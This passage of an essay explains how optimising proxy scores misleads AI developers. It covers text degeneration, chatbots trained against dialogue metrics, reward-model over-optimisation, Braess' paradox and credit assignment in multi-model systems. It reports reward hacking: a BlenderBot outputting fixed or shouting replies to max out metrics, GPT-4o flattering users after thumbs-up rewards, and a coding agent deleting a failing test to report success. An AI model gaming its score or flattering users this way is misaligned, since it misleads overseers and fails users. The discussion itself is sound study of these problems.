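In translation, the original sentence limits what the output can be. When a model continues a story or an article, almost anything could come next, and high probability leads to a different kind of failure. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million weights, write 5,000 continuations of web page openings, each up to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They varied only how they chose each word from the model's probabilities. They counted a text as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

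| Way of choosing words | Perplexity of the text | Texts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable word each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| At random, following the model's probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| At random, leaving out the least likely words | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Text written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |

Given an opening about unicorns that speak English, beam search produced a sentence about the researchers and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Purely random choice produced a herd of cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge". The method in the fourth row, which Holtzman and colleagues named nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest group of words that together hold 95% of the probability. Its output was the closest to human text in perplexity and did best on a measure that combines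 human judgments with statistics.

The loops reinforce themselves because each time a phrase appears, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Human text, by contrast, regularly moves from predictable words to surprising ones. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, and they doubted that larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective would overcome the repetition.

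The apparent conflict with the Meena result arises partly because the two studies used perplexity differently. Adiwardana and colleagues measured how well a model predicted people's text, where lower is better. Holtzman and colleagues measured how predictable the model's own text was. The best value for that measure is close to that of human writing, so a text can be too predictable as well as too strange. People still use this second measure to judge quality. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model with 13 billion weights scored a handful of sample texts, and one made up of repetitions was among the two with the lowest perplexity. A well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place had the highest. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that the perplexity of generated texts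 on scientific subjects did not predict their factual accuracy.

### A chatbot trained to please dialogue metrics

A score designed to judge conversation might hold up better than likelihood, which may just be a crude objective. Researchers have built such scores by training models to rate replies, and some agree fairly well with human judgment. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used each of six such scores as a reward. They had the first BlenderBot reply to messages from a collection of conversations and adjusted its weights to raise the score. They did this with three collections, repeated each run ten times and kept the run with the highest score.

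The chatbot more or less stopped conversing. Depending on the metric, it ended up repeating the user's words, filling a template with them, or giving one fixed reply to everything. These are results from two of the collections, one of everyday conversations and one of emotional ones:

| Metric and collection | What the chatbot ended up saying | Its score | Score of human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
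| MAUDE, everyday | Always "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| BlenderLM, emotional | Always "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" | 0.333 | 0.264 |
| USR retrieval, everyday | The user's own words, slightly changed | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| USR full, everyday | "I'm not sure if I'd like to", followed by words from the conversation | 7.091 | 7.904 |
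| ATT, everyday | A fixed string of exclamation marks, asterisks and mild swearing | 0.435 | 0.0006 |

The trained chatbot outscored human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations of metric and collection. The shouting scored more than 700 times as high as the human replies on ATT, a metric meant to tell human replies from machine ones. On five of the six metrics, an untrained program could score highly just by copying the conversation so far.

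Deriu and colleagues kept the best of ten runs, so their results show what training can find, and they may not be typical. But an ordinary developer would also keep the run with the highest score. One of the fixed replies, "What happened, if you don't mind me asking?", is a good answer to somebody who has had a bad day. A tester who saw it once would probably approve, and would notice the problem only when a second message got the same reply.

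### Goodhart's law

Perplexity ranked versions of Meena almost perfectly, but the most probable translation was often blank, and metrics that agreed with human ratings gave gibberish the highest scores. These results differ because the scores were optimized to different degrees.

Any proxy can be thought of as the thing people want plus an error. The Meena researchers compared a modest number of normally trained models, whose real differences in quality were large compared with the errors, so the ranking came out right. An exact search looks through a vast number of outputs, including very odd ones, and returns the one with the highest score. Some of those outputs will have enormous errors in their favour, and the search will find them. Long training against a metric does much the same.

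Goodhart's law, which came up earlier as a warning about metrics, is the general form of this: a measure that tracked something well can stop tracking it when people start to optimise it. In its mildest form, the law says only that the best-scoring candidate is worse than its score suggests. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, then

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

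where quality and score are both measured from their averages. If the error varies as much as the quality does, a reply that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points above it. This is disappointing, but a higher score still means a better reply, and a team could go on optimising without harm.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula to show that a worse problem must sometimes occur, because in their experiments quality eventually fell while the score kept rising. One possible cause is that the proxy works for ordinary outputs but fails for extreme ones. For example, a metric trained on normal replies has no basis for scoring a string of asterisks.

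### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao and colleagues ran experiments on a method that chatbot developers still use. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any response. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and *over-optimisation* means training for a high score so far that the true result gets worse.

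Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against a small model and tracked how the large one scored the results. In the simplest version, they generated n responses and kept the one that the small model scored highest.

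The true score rose at first, peaked and then declined. For this best-of-n method, a short formula fitted the results:

gain in true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected responses have moved from what the chatbot would have written without the reward's influence. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) α is how quickly the true score improves at the start, and β is how quickly the errors offset that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is greatest at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4 the gain is gone, and beyond that the chatbot is worse than before the optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000.

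Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely learned anything. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but it didn't exploit the reward model's errors any more.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how much more data would help. It used a similar set-up with newer models, including one with 70 billion weights as a stand-in for people, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Leaving constants aside, this means that the 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the highest gain by about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion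 to the data fits badly. According to the paper's theory, the safe amount of optimisation also rises only with the logarithm of the data, and a developer who goes further risks making the chatbot worse.

Both teams used a model in place of real people, so the peak could come at a different point for a real product. Even then, the reward alone probably wouldn't show that the peak had passed. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the small model's score keeps rising past the peak, so someone who could see only that score would have no reason to stop.

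### "Then the objective was wrong"

A defender of objectives can reasonably reply that an empty translation only means that the designers wrote down the wrong objective and should write a better one. On this view, the failure is no argument against optimisation.

This is right as engineering advice. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) blamed the likelihood objective for repetitive text and added a penalty for giving high probability to repeats. The resulting model wrote less repetitive text at the same perplexity, and human judges preferred its ordinary beam search output to nucleus sampling. In theoretical work on what to measure instead of the loss, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that a pretrained model's later success depends on whether it gives enough probability to good answers, since further training can only strengthen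 answers that the model sometimes produces. The paper also argues that the usual loss can be a poor guide to this.

But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim they meant to defend. Premise 1 is about the objective a system actually has. If every failure proves that the objective was wrong, then the premise holds only for right objectives, and a buyer can learn nothing from a high score until somebody has established that the system's objective is right. Nobody can establish that from the score. Stahlberg and Byrne found the empty translations by looking at outputs, and the Meena team found the repetitions by reading conversations. In Welleck and colleagues' experiment, perplexity was the same before and after the repair.

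A repaired objective also needs checking. The standard remedy for short translations is to divide the log-probability of a translation by its length. Stahlberg and Byrne tried this with exact search on about half of their test sentences. BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4, a large improvement, and the translations were about the right length. The score was still slightly below the 37.0 that plain beam search reached without the remedy, so the highest-rated translations were no better than those found by a search that can miss higher-rated ones. The metrics that Deriu and colleagues broke were also repairs, developed because BLEU judged conversation badly. Other objectives that sound closer to the purpose have gaps too. Code can pass every test and be unusable, and when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, the chatbot began to flatter people.

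It looks unlikely that anyone could write an objective so good that no further check is necessary, given a 2022 result by Skalse and others that Aouad and colleagues cite. A proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Apart from trivial cases, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward does, so close agreement isn't enough. Such an objective is easy to write for a task like multiplying numbers, but nobody knows how to write one for being good company in a conversation, or how to recognise it if they had it.

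The defender can fairly reply that human ratings are scores too. Crowdworkers judged most of the trivial program's replies sensible, so a chatbot trained on sensibleness alone might well have learned to give almost nothing but stock answers. Ratings are a useful check mainly because the system wasn't trained to improve them. Once a team starts tuning its system on the ratings, as the Meena researchers did when they chose a better way of picking words, the ratings start to become less useful as a check, and the team needs evidence from a measure it hasn't yet optimised.

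## Why good components can make a bad system

Suppose the problems of the previous section have been avoided, so that each component's score measures exactly what that component should do. Premise 2 is that if all these scores are high, the assembled system will work well. This premise can fail because small errors in the components add up. It can also fail when every component does its job perfectly, because nobody specified how the jobs fit together. Improving the components helps only with the first problem.

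### How small errors add up

Take an assistant with four components in a row, each of them right 90% of the time, and suppose that a request succeeds only if all four are right. If the errors are independent, the success rate is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66%. Errors often aren't independent, though. A user who mumbles over a bad phone line may defeat all four components at once. If the errors always fall on the same requests, 90% of requests succeed. If no two errors ever fall on the same request, each component spoils a different 10%, and only 60% succeed. A team that knows nothing except the four scores can therefore conclude only that the success rate lies somewhere between 60% and 90%. With ten such components, the range runs from 0% to 90%, and independent errors would give 35%.

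The assumption that one error ruins the request does not always hold. If an assistant reads the alarm time back, the user can correct it, so a system can do better than you would expect from its components' scores. It can also do worse, because the 90% usually comes from a test on correct inputs, and a component that receives a wrong input will probably be right less than 90% of the time.

### Perfect components with a bad result

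Road traffic is a clear example of a system that fails without any component making a mistake. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, use it to explain a problem in computer networks, where each router (a machine that passes data on) often just sends data along whichever path is best for that data.

Two routes connect a pair of towns. Each has one stretch that jams easily, where each driver's travel time is 10 times the number of cars, and one long stretch, where it is 50 plus the number of cars. One route begins with the stretch that jams and the other ends with it. Six drivers split evenly between the routes, so each driver's total travel time is 30 + 53 = 83.

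The authorities then build a short road between the midpoints of the two routes, with a travel time of 10 plus the number of cars on it. A driver can now take both of the stretches that jam and avoid both of the long ones. The first driver to try this has a travel time of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before, and others follow. The drivers end up split evenly, two on each of the three possible routes, and each now has a travel time of 92. No driver can get a shorter trip by being the only one to switch routes, but all six would have shorter trips if they all ignored the new road.

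The problem is that the rule leaves out each driver's effect on the others. The first driver to switch saved 2 but added 10 to the cost of each of the three drivers already on the second stretch that jams. The two drivers still on the long stretch saved 1 each, so the total cost rose by 26. Every driver followed the rule perfectly, so testing any one driver would reveal no fault, and more accurate traffic information wouldn't help.

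Machine learning teams can make a system worse by approving changes that were each judged separately. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself in rounds. One version accepted seven changes in a single round, each safe on its own. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds did not fix the problem.

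Möller, Krebber and colleagues, in *INSPIRE*, tested a voice-controlled home in early 2004 with the most obvious source of errors removed. The full system wasn't ready, so a hidden person stood in for the speech recogniser, which made recognition nearly perfect. The 24 test users gave the system an average of 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, with individual ratings from 1.1 to 4.2. The researchers found the average encouraging, but near-perfect recognition had not been enough to please everybody.

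### Sixteen versions of a booking assistant

The most direct test of Premise 2 is to assemble many systems from components with known scores and see which systems work. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this with 16 versions of an assistant that helps people find restaurants, trains and tourist attractions. Four were full pipelines, with separate components for understanding the user, recording what the user wants (the state tracker), choosing an action and writing the reply. Most of the others merged two or more of these jobs, and two were single models that turned the conversation directly into a reply.

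Each version was tested on the same 1,000 user goals, such as finding a Japanese restaurant in the city centre and getting its phone number. A simulated user, a program with many hand-written rules, pursued each goal in written English. A conversation counted as a success only if, within 20 turns, the assistant gave all the requested information and offered something that met every condition.

The best version succeeded 80.9% of the time. It used a trained language model to understand the user, hand-written rules to keep the record and choose actions, and a simple reply component that picked a suitable sentence from a collection of human conversations. Takanobu and colleagues then replaced only the reply component with a trained generator. The generator scored 51.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reply, while the simple component scored 33.1. But with the generator, the assistant's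 success rate fell to 43.0%, and the average conversation grew from 6.8 turns to 13.4.

Takanobu and colleagues suggest that a booking assistant needs correct details more than human-like wording. BLEU gives little weight to a single wrong word, but if that word is the departure time, the reply is useless. The generator left out or wrongly added details at a rate of 3.1%, which looks too low to halve the success rate on its own. The simulated user may be part of the explanation, because its ability to understand replies came from the same collection of conversations and so probably worked best on sentences taken straight from there. People didn't test this version, and the drop might have been smaller if they had.

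The state trackers are an even stranger case. In these four versions, only the tracker differs:

| State tracker | Turns with a fully correct record | Success rate of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| MDBT | 15.57% | 18.8% |
| SUMBT | 46.65% | 27.8% |
| TRADE | 48.62% | 22.4% |
| COMER | 48.79% | 17.3% |

TRADE was more accurate than SUMBT but made a less successful assistant. COMER was the most accurate tracker and made the least successful assistant, slightly behind MDBT, whose record was right less than a third as often as COMER's. With 1,000 goals, the small gap in success between COMER and MDBT could be chance, but the gap between TRADE and SUMBT probably isn't. Takanobu and colleagues think mistakes in the labels may be responsible. If some of the "correct" records are wrong, a tracker can gain accuracy by learning to reproduce the mistakes.

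Errors also add up within a single component, such as one of these trackers. SUMBT recorded 96.4% of individual details correctly, but because a record contains many details, it got the whole record right less than half the time.

All four versions did far worse than the pipeline with hand-written rules, which reached 80.9%, mainly because the trackers don't pass on everything the next component needs. They record only conditions, such as a price range or an area. If the user asks the assistant to confirm the time of a booking, the record has no place for that request, so the component that chooses the next action never receives it. The tracker's score doesn't reveal the problem because the correct records used for scoring have no place for the request either, so even a tracker with 100% accuracy would lose it.

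Another reason for the mismatch is that component tests usually supply correct inputs, here the true record of the conversation so far and the right database results. In use, either may be wrong. One of the single-model versions had a success rate of 45.3% when tested one turn at a time, as is usual, and 11.8% in whole conversations. The other fell from 60.4% to 48.5%. The two tests count success differently, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

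In one conversation with the SUMBT version, the tracker missed the price range that the user wanted. The assistant then chose its actions based on the faulty record, and the conversation got stuck, with the simulated user repeatedly asking for a postcode.

Errors had more chances to add up when goals were more complicated. Takanobu and colleagues tested several versions on 100 goals each with one, two and three subjects, such as restaurants. The best version succeeded on 87% of goals with one subject, 78% of those with two and 69% of those with three. If it had an independent 87% chance of success on each subject, the last two figures would be 76% and 66%, which is close to the actual results. The SUMBT version's success rate fell from 41% to 17% to 0%. Another version didn't fit the pattern, with rates of 55%, 59% and 0%.

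Some component scores in this study were useful. The better of two understanding components also made the better assistant, by 80.9% to 77.6%. Two of the merged components, HDSA and LaRL, each chose the action and wrote the reply. HDSA had the higher BLEU score, 23.6 to 12.8, but LaRL had the higher rate of task success, both when tested as a component (79.2% to 68.9%) and in the full assistant (47.7% to 34.3%). A component score seems to be a better guide when it measures something close to the purpose of the whole system.

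Finally, 100 crowdworkers tried each of five versions. The best version's success rate fell from 80.9% with the simulated user to 62% with people, and another version's fell from 40.4% to 14%. The assistants and the simulated user had all learned from the same conversations, and real people phrased things in ways those conversations didn't cover. The SUMBT version's success rate barely changed, at 27% with people, so it moved from last place to second. With 100 people per version, some of this reordering could be chance. A test of the whole system can also mislead if the simulated user is too much like the training data.

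### Improvements that make a system worse

Takanobu and colleagues chose among ready-made components and did not retrain the rest of the assistant around each new one. A defender of Premise 2 could say that a better component will improve the system once the other components have adapted to it.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that even this can be false. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it makes a model better on its own test but makes at least one later model in the system worse, even after engineers retrain the later models on the new outputs.

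In ordinary software, a programmer can usually replace a sorting routine with a faster one safely, because the specification fixes what the routine must return. A trained model has no such specification. Other models learn to rely on patterns and errors in its outputs, and an update can change these without anyone noticing.

Retraining can fail to repair the damage because the update has removed information. A model might get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, so a later model that relies on its outputs can't tell a poodle from a beagle. Retraining can also fail because the new outputs, though more accurate, may form a pattern that the later model is too simple to use or needs more training examples to learn.

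Two models that feed the same later model can also become too similar. Suppose a spam filter combines two detectors and blocks a message if either flags it. In a batch with ten spam messages, the first detector catches six and the second catches eight. Both catch four of the same messages, so together they catch all ten. The team then replaces the first detector with a better one that catches eight. But these are the same eight that the second catches, so the filter now misses two. Retraining the rule that combines the detectors can't help, because neither one flags the two missed messages. The numbers are invented, but Wu and colleagues describe a similar case.

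They also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. The system has two cameras side by side, and an object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. The first model estimates this shift, which engineers call disparity, for every point. The shift is large for near objects and small for distant ones, and the system calculates

distance = constant ÷ disparity

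Later models use these distances to find cars and pedestrians.

The original disparity model was trained to minimise errors in distance. Wu and colleagues trained a new version to minimise errors in disparity instead, and the average disparity error on the test fell from 1.28 to 1.21. But when they retrained the car detector on the new outputs, its average precision, a standard detection score where higher is better, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. A second type of car detector also got slightly worse.

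Some invented numbers help explain why. If the constant is 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and a car 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. If the model underestimates both disparities by 1, the near car seems to be 10.3 metres away, which hardly matters, but the far car seems to be 57 metres away. The two disparity errors count equally, but the distance error is about 28 times as large for the far car. The new model had become more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate further away, where most of the cars were.

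This explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. One pedestrian detector's score still fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The detector had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones had become noisier, which apparently made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the detector scored 34.20 with the new model and 30.53 with the old one. That only returned it to about its original score.

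The car detector's score fell only slightly, and with perfect disparities it was 68.06, far above its score with either version. Accurate disparities do help detection, but an average error can fall while the errors that matter to the next component grow.

### When a local score serves the whole

If component scores can mislead, a designer would like to know which ones can't. Wolpert and Tumer give a formal condition. Call the state of all the components z, the system's score G(z), and the score of component i gᵢ(z). The component scores are aligned with the system's score if, for every component i and any two states z and z′ that differ only in component i,

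gᵢ(z′) > gᵢ(z) exactly when G(z′) > G(z)

Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored when a change to one component, with the others held fixed, raises that component's score if and only if it raises the system's score.

Good components can make a bad system even when their scores add up to the system's score. In the road example, the system's score is the sum of the six drivers' scores, but each driver improved their own score by making other drivers' scores worse.

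The easiest way to meet the condition is to give every component the score of the whole system. This is aligned by definition, but it makes learning slow. If a hundred components change at once and the system's score goes up, the score doesn't show which changes helped. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* measured this in a simulation called the bar problem, in which many agents each decide when to go to a bar that can become too crowded. Agents that received the whole system's score eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took more than 4 times as long as agents with a more specific reward in one setting, and more than 30 times as long in another.

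That more specific reward comes from subtracting the part of the system's score that the component can't affect. Replace component i with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, and leave everything else as it was. The difference reward for component i is

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with component i replaced by the default)

The proof that this is aligned takes one step. The second term doesn't depend on what component i does, because the default has replaced it. So if only component i changes, the second term stays the same and

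Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z)

The component's reward rises or falls by exactly as much as the system's score. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other components. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

In the road example, a driver who considers only personal cost lowers it by 2 by switching to the new road. Under the difference reward, switching reduces the same driver's reward by 26, the total increase in everyone's costs, so the driver has no reason to switch. Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea in simulated data networks. Routers that each chose their own lowest-cost path produced costs up to 32% higher than routers that learned from an approximate difference reward, even though the learning routers had only estimates of the costs.

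### Two components that get stuck

An aligned score can still leave a system in a poor state. Suppose one component writes notes on a conversation and another reads them to compose a reply. Each can use an old format or a new one. The system scores 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. The old format is the default for both.

| Writer | Reader | System's score | Writer's difference reward | Reader's difference reward |
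|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| New | Old | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Old | New | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Old | Old | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

When the writer and the reader both start with the old format, either one's reward falls from 0 to −1 if it switches alone. These rewards are correct, because switching alone also lowers the system's score from 1 to 0. So neither switches, and the system's score stays at 1 when it could be 2. Both would have to switch at once to reach 2, but the condition for alignment only covers changes to one component at a time.

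*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores in this example to study two learning agents. Each agent picks the better option with some probability and adjusts that probability to raise the shared score. If both start with a probability below one third, learning drives them to the worse of the two matching pairs, even though they share a goal and can see everything. A single learner that chose for both agents would not get stuck there. The paper also proves that a strong enough bonus for keeping choices random can prevent this under certain conditions. But the agents then maximise the score plus the bonus, which may not maximise the score itself.

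Ranking components one by one can miss the best combination, because their errors may cancel out. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert study how to choose a set of faulty measuring devices so that their average is as accurate as possible. Suppose that three devices are off by +1, +5 and −5. The first is the most accurate on its own, with an error of 1. Averaging it with the second raises the error to 3, and averaging it with the third raises it to 2. But averaging the two worst devices gives an error of 0.

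### Learned scores for teams of language models

To calculate the difference reward, you need the system's score with one component replaced. That score is easy to work out for a simple formula, but many current AI systems combine several language models with search engines and other tools, and the only way to get the score for these is to run the system again with the replacement.

In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the need for full system runs by training a separate reward model for each component. The model predicts which of that component's outputs will help the whole system. To get training data, they run the system up to the component and sample two different outputs. They then run the rest of the system several times from each output and label the one with the higher average final score as better. After training on enough of these comparisons, the reward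 model can score new outputs without a full run, and engineers can use it to improve the component's instructions, settings or weights.

A local reward of this kind can go out of date. When one component changes, an output that used to help it may no longer do so, and later components receive inputs that their reward models were not trained on. Optimas therefore collects a few new comparisons after each change and uses them to adjust the reward models.

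The method improved all five systems in the experiments. For a system that answers questions requiring several documents, the score for matching the correct answer rose from 33.8 to 50.5, while a product recommender's accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 24.2%. On average, the results were 11.92% better, in relative terms, than those of the best competing method for each task. One competing method, DSPy, greatly improved the question-answering system but made the recommender worse.

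Wu, Sarthi and colleagues also tested whether a good judge could spot the better output just by reading it. They showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, pairs of outputs from single components, along with 20 examples. It picked the one that led to the better final result 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. The trained reward models were right 78% of the time. A stronger current model might do better, but part of the difficulty would remain, because whether an output is good depends on what the next component does with it, and that isn't visible in the output.

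Faults in the system's score also carry over to the local rewards. In the document task, the reward model learned to score short answers higher, because the final score measured word overlap with a short correct answer. This is sensible if users want short answers, but not if they want explanations. The method can also still fall into the trap of the two note formats, since its proof guarantees only that the system ends up where no change to a single component would help.

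Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply difference rewards directly to language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. They train a pair of models to solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver uses it to give the answer. The usual method rewards both models if the answer is right. But in some pairings the Solver did better alone, so this method could reward a Thinker that was useless or harmful. They instead reward the Thinker with the pair's result minus the result the Solver gets alone.

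On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, this raised accuracy by 1 to 2.2 points over the shared reward for each of four base models. Results on other tests were mixed, and on a smaller competition test one model gained 15 points over the shared reward while another lost 12.5. The method needs extra runs to score the Solver alone, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

Removing a component may be the wrong comparison. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that the other models then receive something they would never normally see, so the result measures the value of having the component at all rather than the value of its particular message. They instead replace the message with another that the same model might have written, and rerun everything that follows. With four reruns per message, their ranking of alternative messages had a correlation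 of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 reruns. Two 16-rerun rankings agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.73. A model trained to predict the value of messages without reruns reached 0.29. Training a two-model team this way raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 8.28 points over the stronger of two existing methods.

The reruns are accurate only if the system has recorded everything that affects what happens next. That is possible for models that only exchange text, but a system that has already sent an email or sold a ticket can't go back and try a different message. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, adds that the computation they need grows with the number of messages and the length of the run. Research on such teams is at an early stage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to divide credit for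 a result when training language models, covers 69 papers, only six of which concern several agents.

### Training the whole system at once

If separate scores cause these problems, an obvious remedy is end-to-end training, which trains all the components together on the final result instead. A model that learned to track a conversation and reply to it at the same time would have no fixed record format in which a request could get lost. It could also change two internal steps at once, which makes it easier to escape the trap of the two note formats, though gradient descent can still get stuck elsewhere.

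Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues (2020) make a good case for this approach in *TicketTalk*. They trained one model on 10,000 example conversations to sell cinema tickets. It wrote both the replies and the commands that look up films or book seats. Human raters judged that 86.5% of its replies made sense, almost the same share as for replies written by people, and that 93.9% of its commands were correct.

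However, the raters judged one reply at a time, and each followed a conversation that a person had written, so the test didn't measure how the model's mistakes would affect its later replies. If each reply had an independent 86.5% chance of making sense, only 23% of conversations with ten replies would be free of nonsense. The real figure is probably higher. Human replies got nearly the same rating, so some of the apparent failures must come from strict or careless raters. Finding the real figure would require testing whole conversations with customers.

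Takanobu and colleagues did test whole conversations, and their best pipeline beat the better of two end-to-end models by 80.9% to 48.5%. They credit the detailed labels used to train pipeline components, which specify what the user meant at each turn as well as what the assistant should say. That end-to-end model also learned to predict such labels, which supports their explanation. But using a pipeline wasn't enough by itself, since the one with the trained reply generator scored 43.0%, below the same end-to-end model. The best pipeline owed much to its hand-written rules. All these models date from early 2020 or before, and a current language model would probably do much better at the same task, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach would win today.

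End-to-end training is also often impractical. As Wu and colleagues explain in *Fixes That Fail*, some models belong to outside suppliers who won't let customers change them. Others need retraining every few hours, which is too expensive for a large language model. One model may serve hundreds of others that need different things from it, and anyone training them jointly has to decide which models' errors matter most. Separate components can also be cheaper, because a company can use the same vision model in many different robots.

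Some AI safety researchers prefer to train and check the steps for other reasons. The outcome of a task such as planning a country's economic policy may take decades to appear, and nobody can collect thousands of examples of it, but people can still judge whether each step of the reasoning is sound. Training on outcomes also rewards tricks that fool whoever measures them, and this becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. After end-to-end training, a system's parts may no longer do the jobs their names suggest, which makes them harder to check. In effect, end-to-end training avoids Premise 2 by relying more heavily on Premise 1, that the objective measures what people want.

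Critics reply that companies that sell results will feel strong pressure to train for them. They also doubt that a system with thousands of separately approved steps is easier to understand than a single model with a clear objective. The road network supports their doubt, because every step was simple and correct but the result was still bad. Approving steps one at a time works only if somebody also checks how they combine.

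A team can keep separate components and still judge each change by the whole system's score. Optimas uses local rewards to find promising changes, then adopts a change only if that score improves on a small set of test cases. This rule would have rejected the reply generator with the higher BLEU score if the test cases had been whole conversations.

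## What counts as stupid behaviour, and why average scores hide it

A team that accepts only changes that raise the whole system's score is still relying on an average. Premise 3 is that a system with a high average score will also behave sensibly in individual cases. Testing this premise requires a description of stupid behaviour that two people could apply to the same conversation and mostly agree on.

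### Four signs of stupid behaviour

A system behaves stupidly when it does worse than the information in front of it, or its own recent behaviour, shows that it could. An observer can check a transcript for any of these signs:

1. The system ignores plain context. A user mentions a nut allergy, and two messages later the assistant recommends an almond cake.
2. It contradicts itself without noticing, as BlenderBot 3 did about its own life.
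3. It repeats an action that has just failed, although nothing has changed.
4. It gets something wrong that is easier than what it has just done well. It solves a difficult equation, for example, and then copies the answer down incorrectly.

Many bad answers show none of these signs. The people who rated Meena's replies counted a factual error as a failure to make sense, but a false statement may only mean that the system never learned the truth. Similarly, a chatbot that writes Hungarian badly because it saw little of it in training lacks a skill.

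A system can also pursue an unwanted goal competently. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin looked foolish to anyone who wanted it to collect the coin, but it was very good at reaching the end of the level. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so it can report success is gaming its score, which takes some ingenuity.

One transcript is often not enough to tell these cases apart, but a few more trials may be. A system that lacks a skill tends to fail wherever a task needs that skill. A system with an unwanted goal should keep pursuing it when its surroundings change, and one that is gaming a score should change its behaviour when the scoring changes. A stupid mistake often disappears when somebody asks again.

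In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that several commentators took for a mistake. The move was strong, and AlphaGo won the game. Although the move was surprising, it showed none of the four signs, so it is correctly not classed as stupid under the definition. A good result doesn't prove that a decision was sensible, either. A shopkeeper who orders 500 candles by mistake and sells them all in a power cut was lucky. We have to judge a system's decision by what the system could have known at the time.

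Context can also excuse behaviour that seems to fit the list. Reloading a web page after an error is reasonable, because the fault may be temporary. A chatbot can reasonably contradict its earlier answer if it says that answer was wrong and corrects it. And if a user asks for a story told by a salesman in a blue blazer, a chatbot that claims to be wearing one is following the request.

### Three chatbots with the same average

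Suppose that 95% of a chatbot's turns are good and that a conversation has 20 turns, so the average conversation contains one bad turn. If the errors are scattered independently, the share of conversations without any is

0.95²⁰ = 0.358

or about 36%. A second chatbot has the same average, but all its errors fall in one conversation in twenty, which is nonsense from beginning to end. The other 95% of its conversations are free of errors. A third makes exactly one mistake in every conversation, so none are free of errors. From the 95% alone, a buyer can conclude only that the share of clean conversations lies somewhere between 0% and 95%.

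Which chatbot is best depends on the use. Someone chatting for fun may forgive one silly remark, and someone who gets pure nonsense can notice and start again. For a travel booking, the scattered errors are probably worse, because a single wrong date can go unnoticed among 19 good turns. The concentrated errors are also dangerous if they always fall on the same people, such as those who write in a particular dialect.

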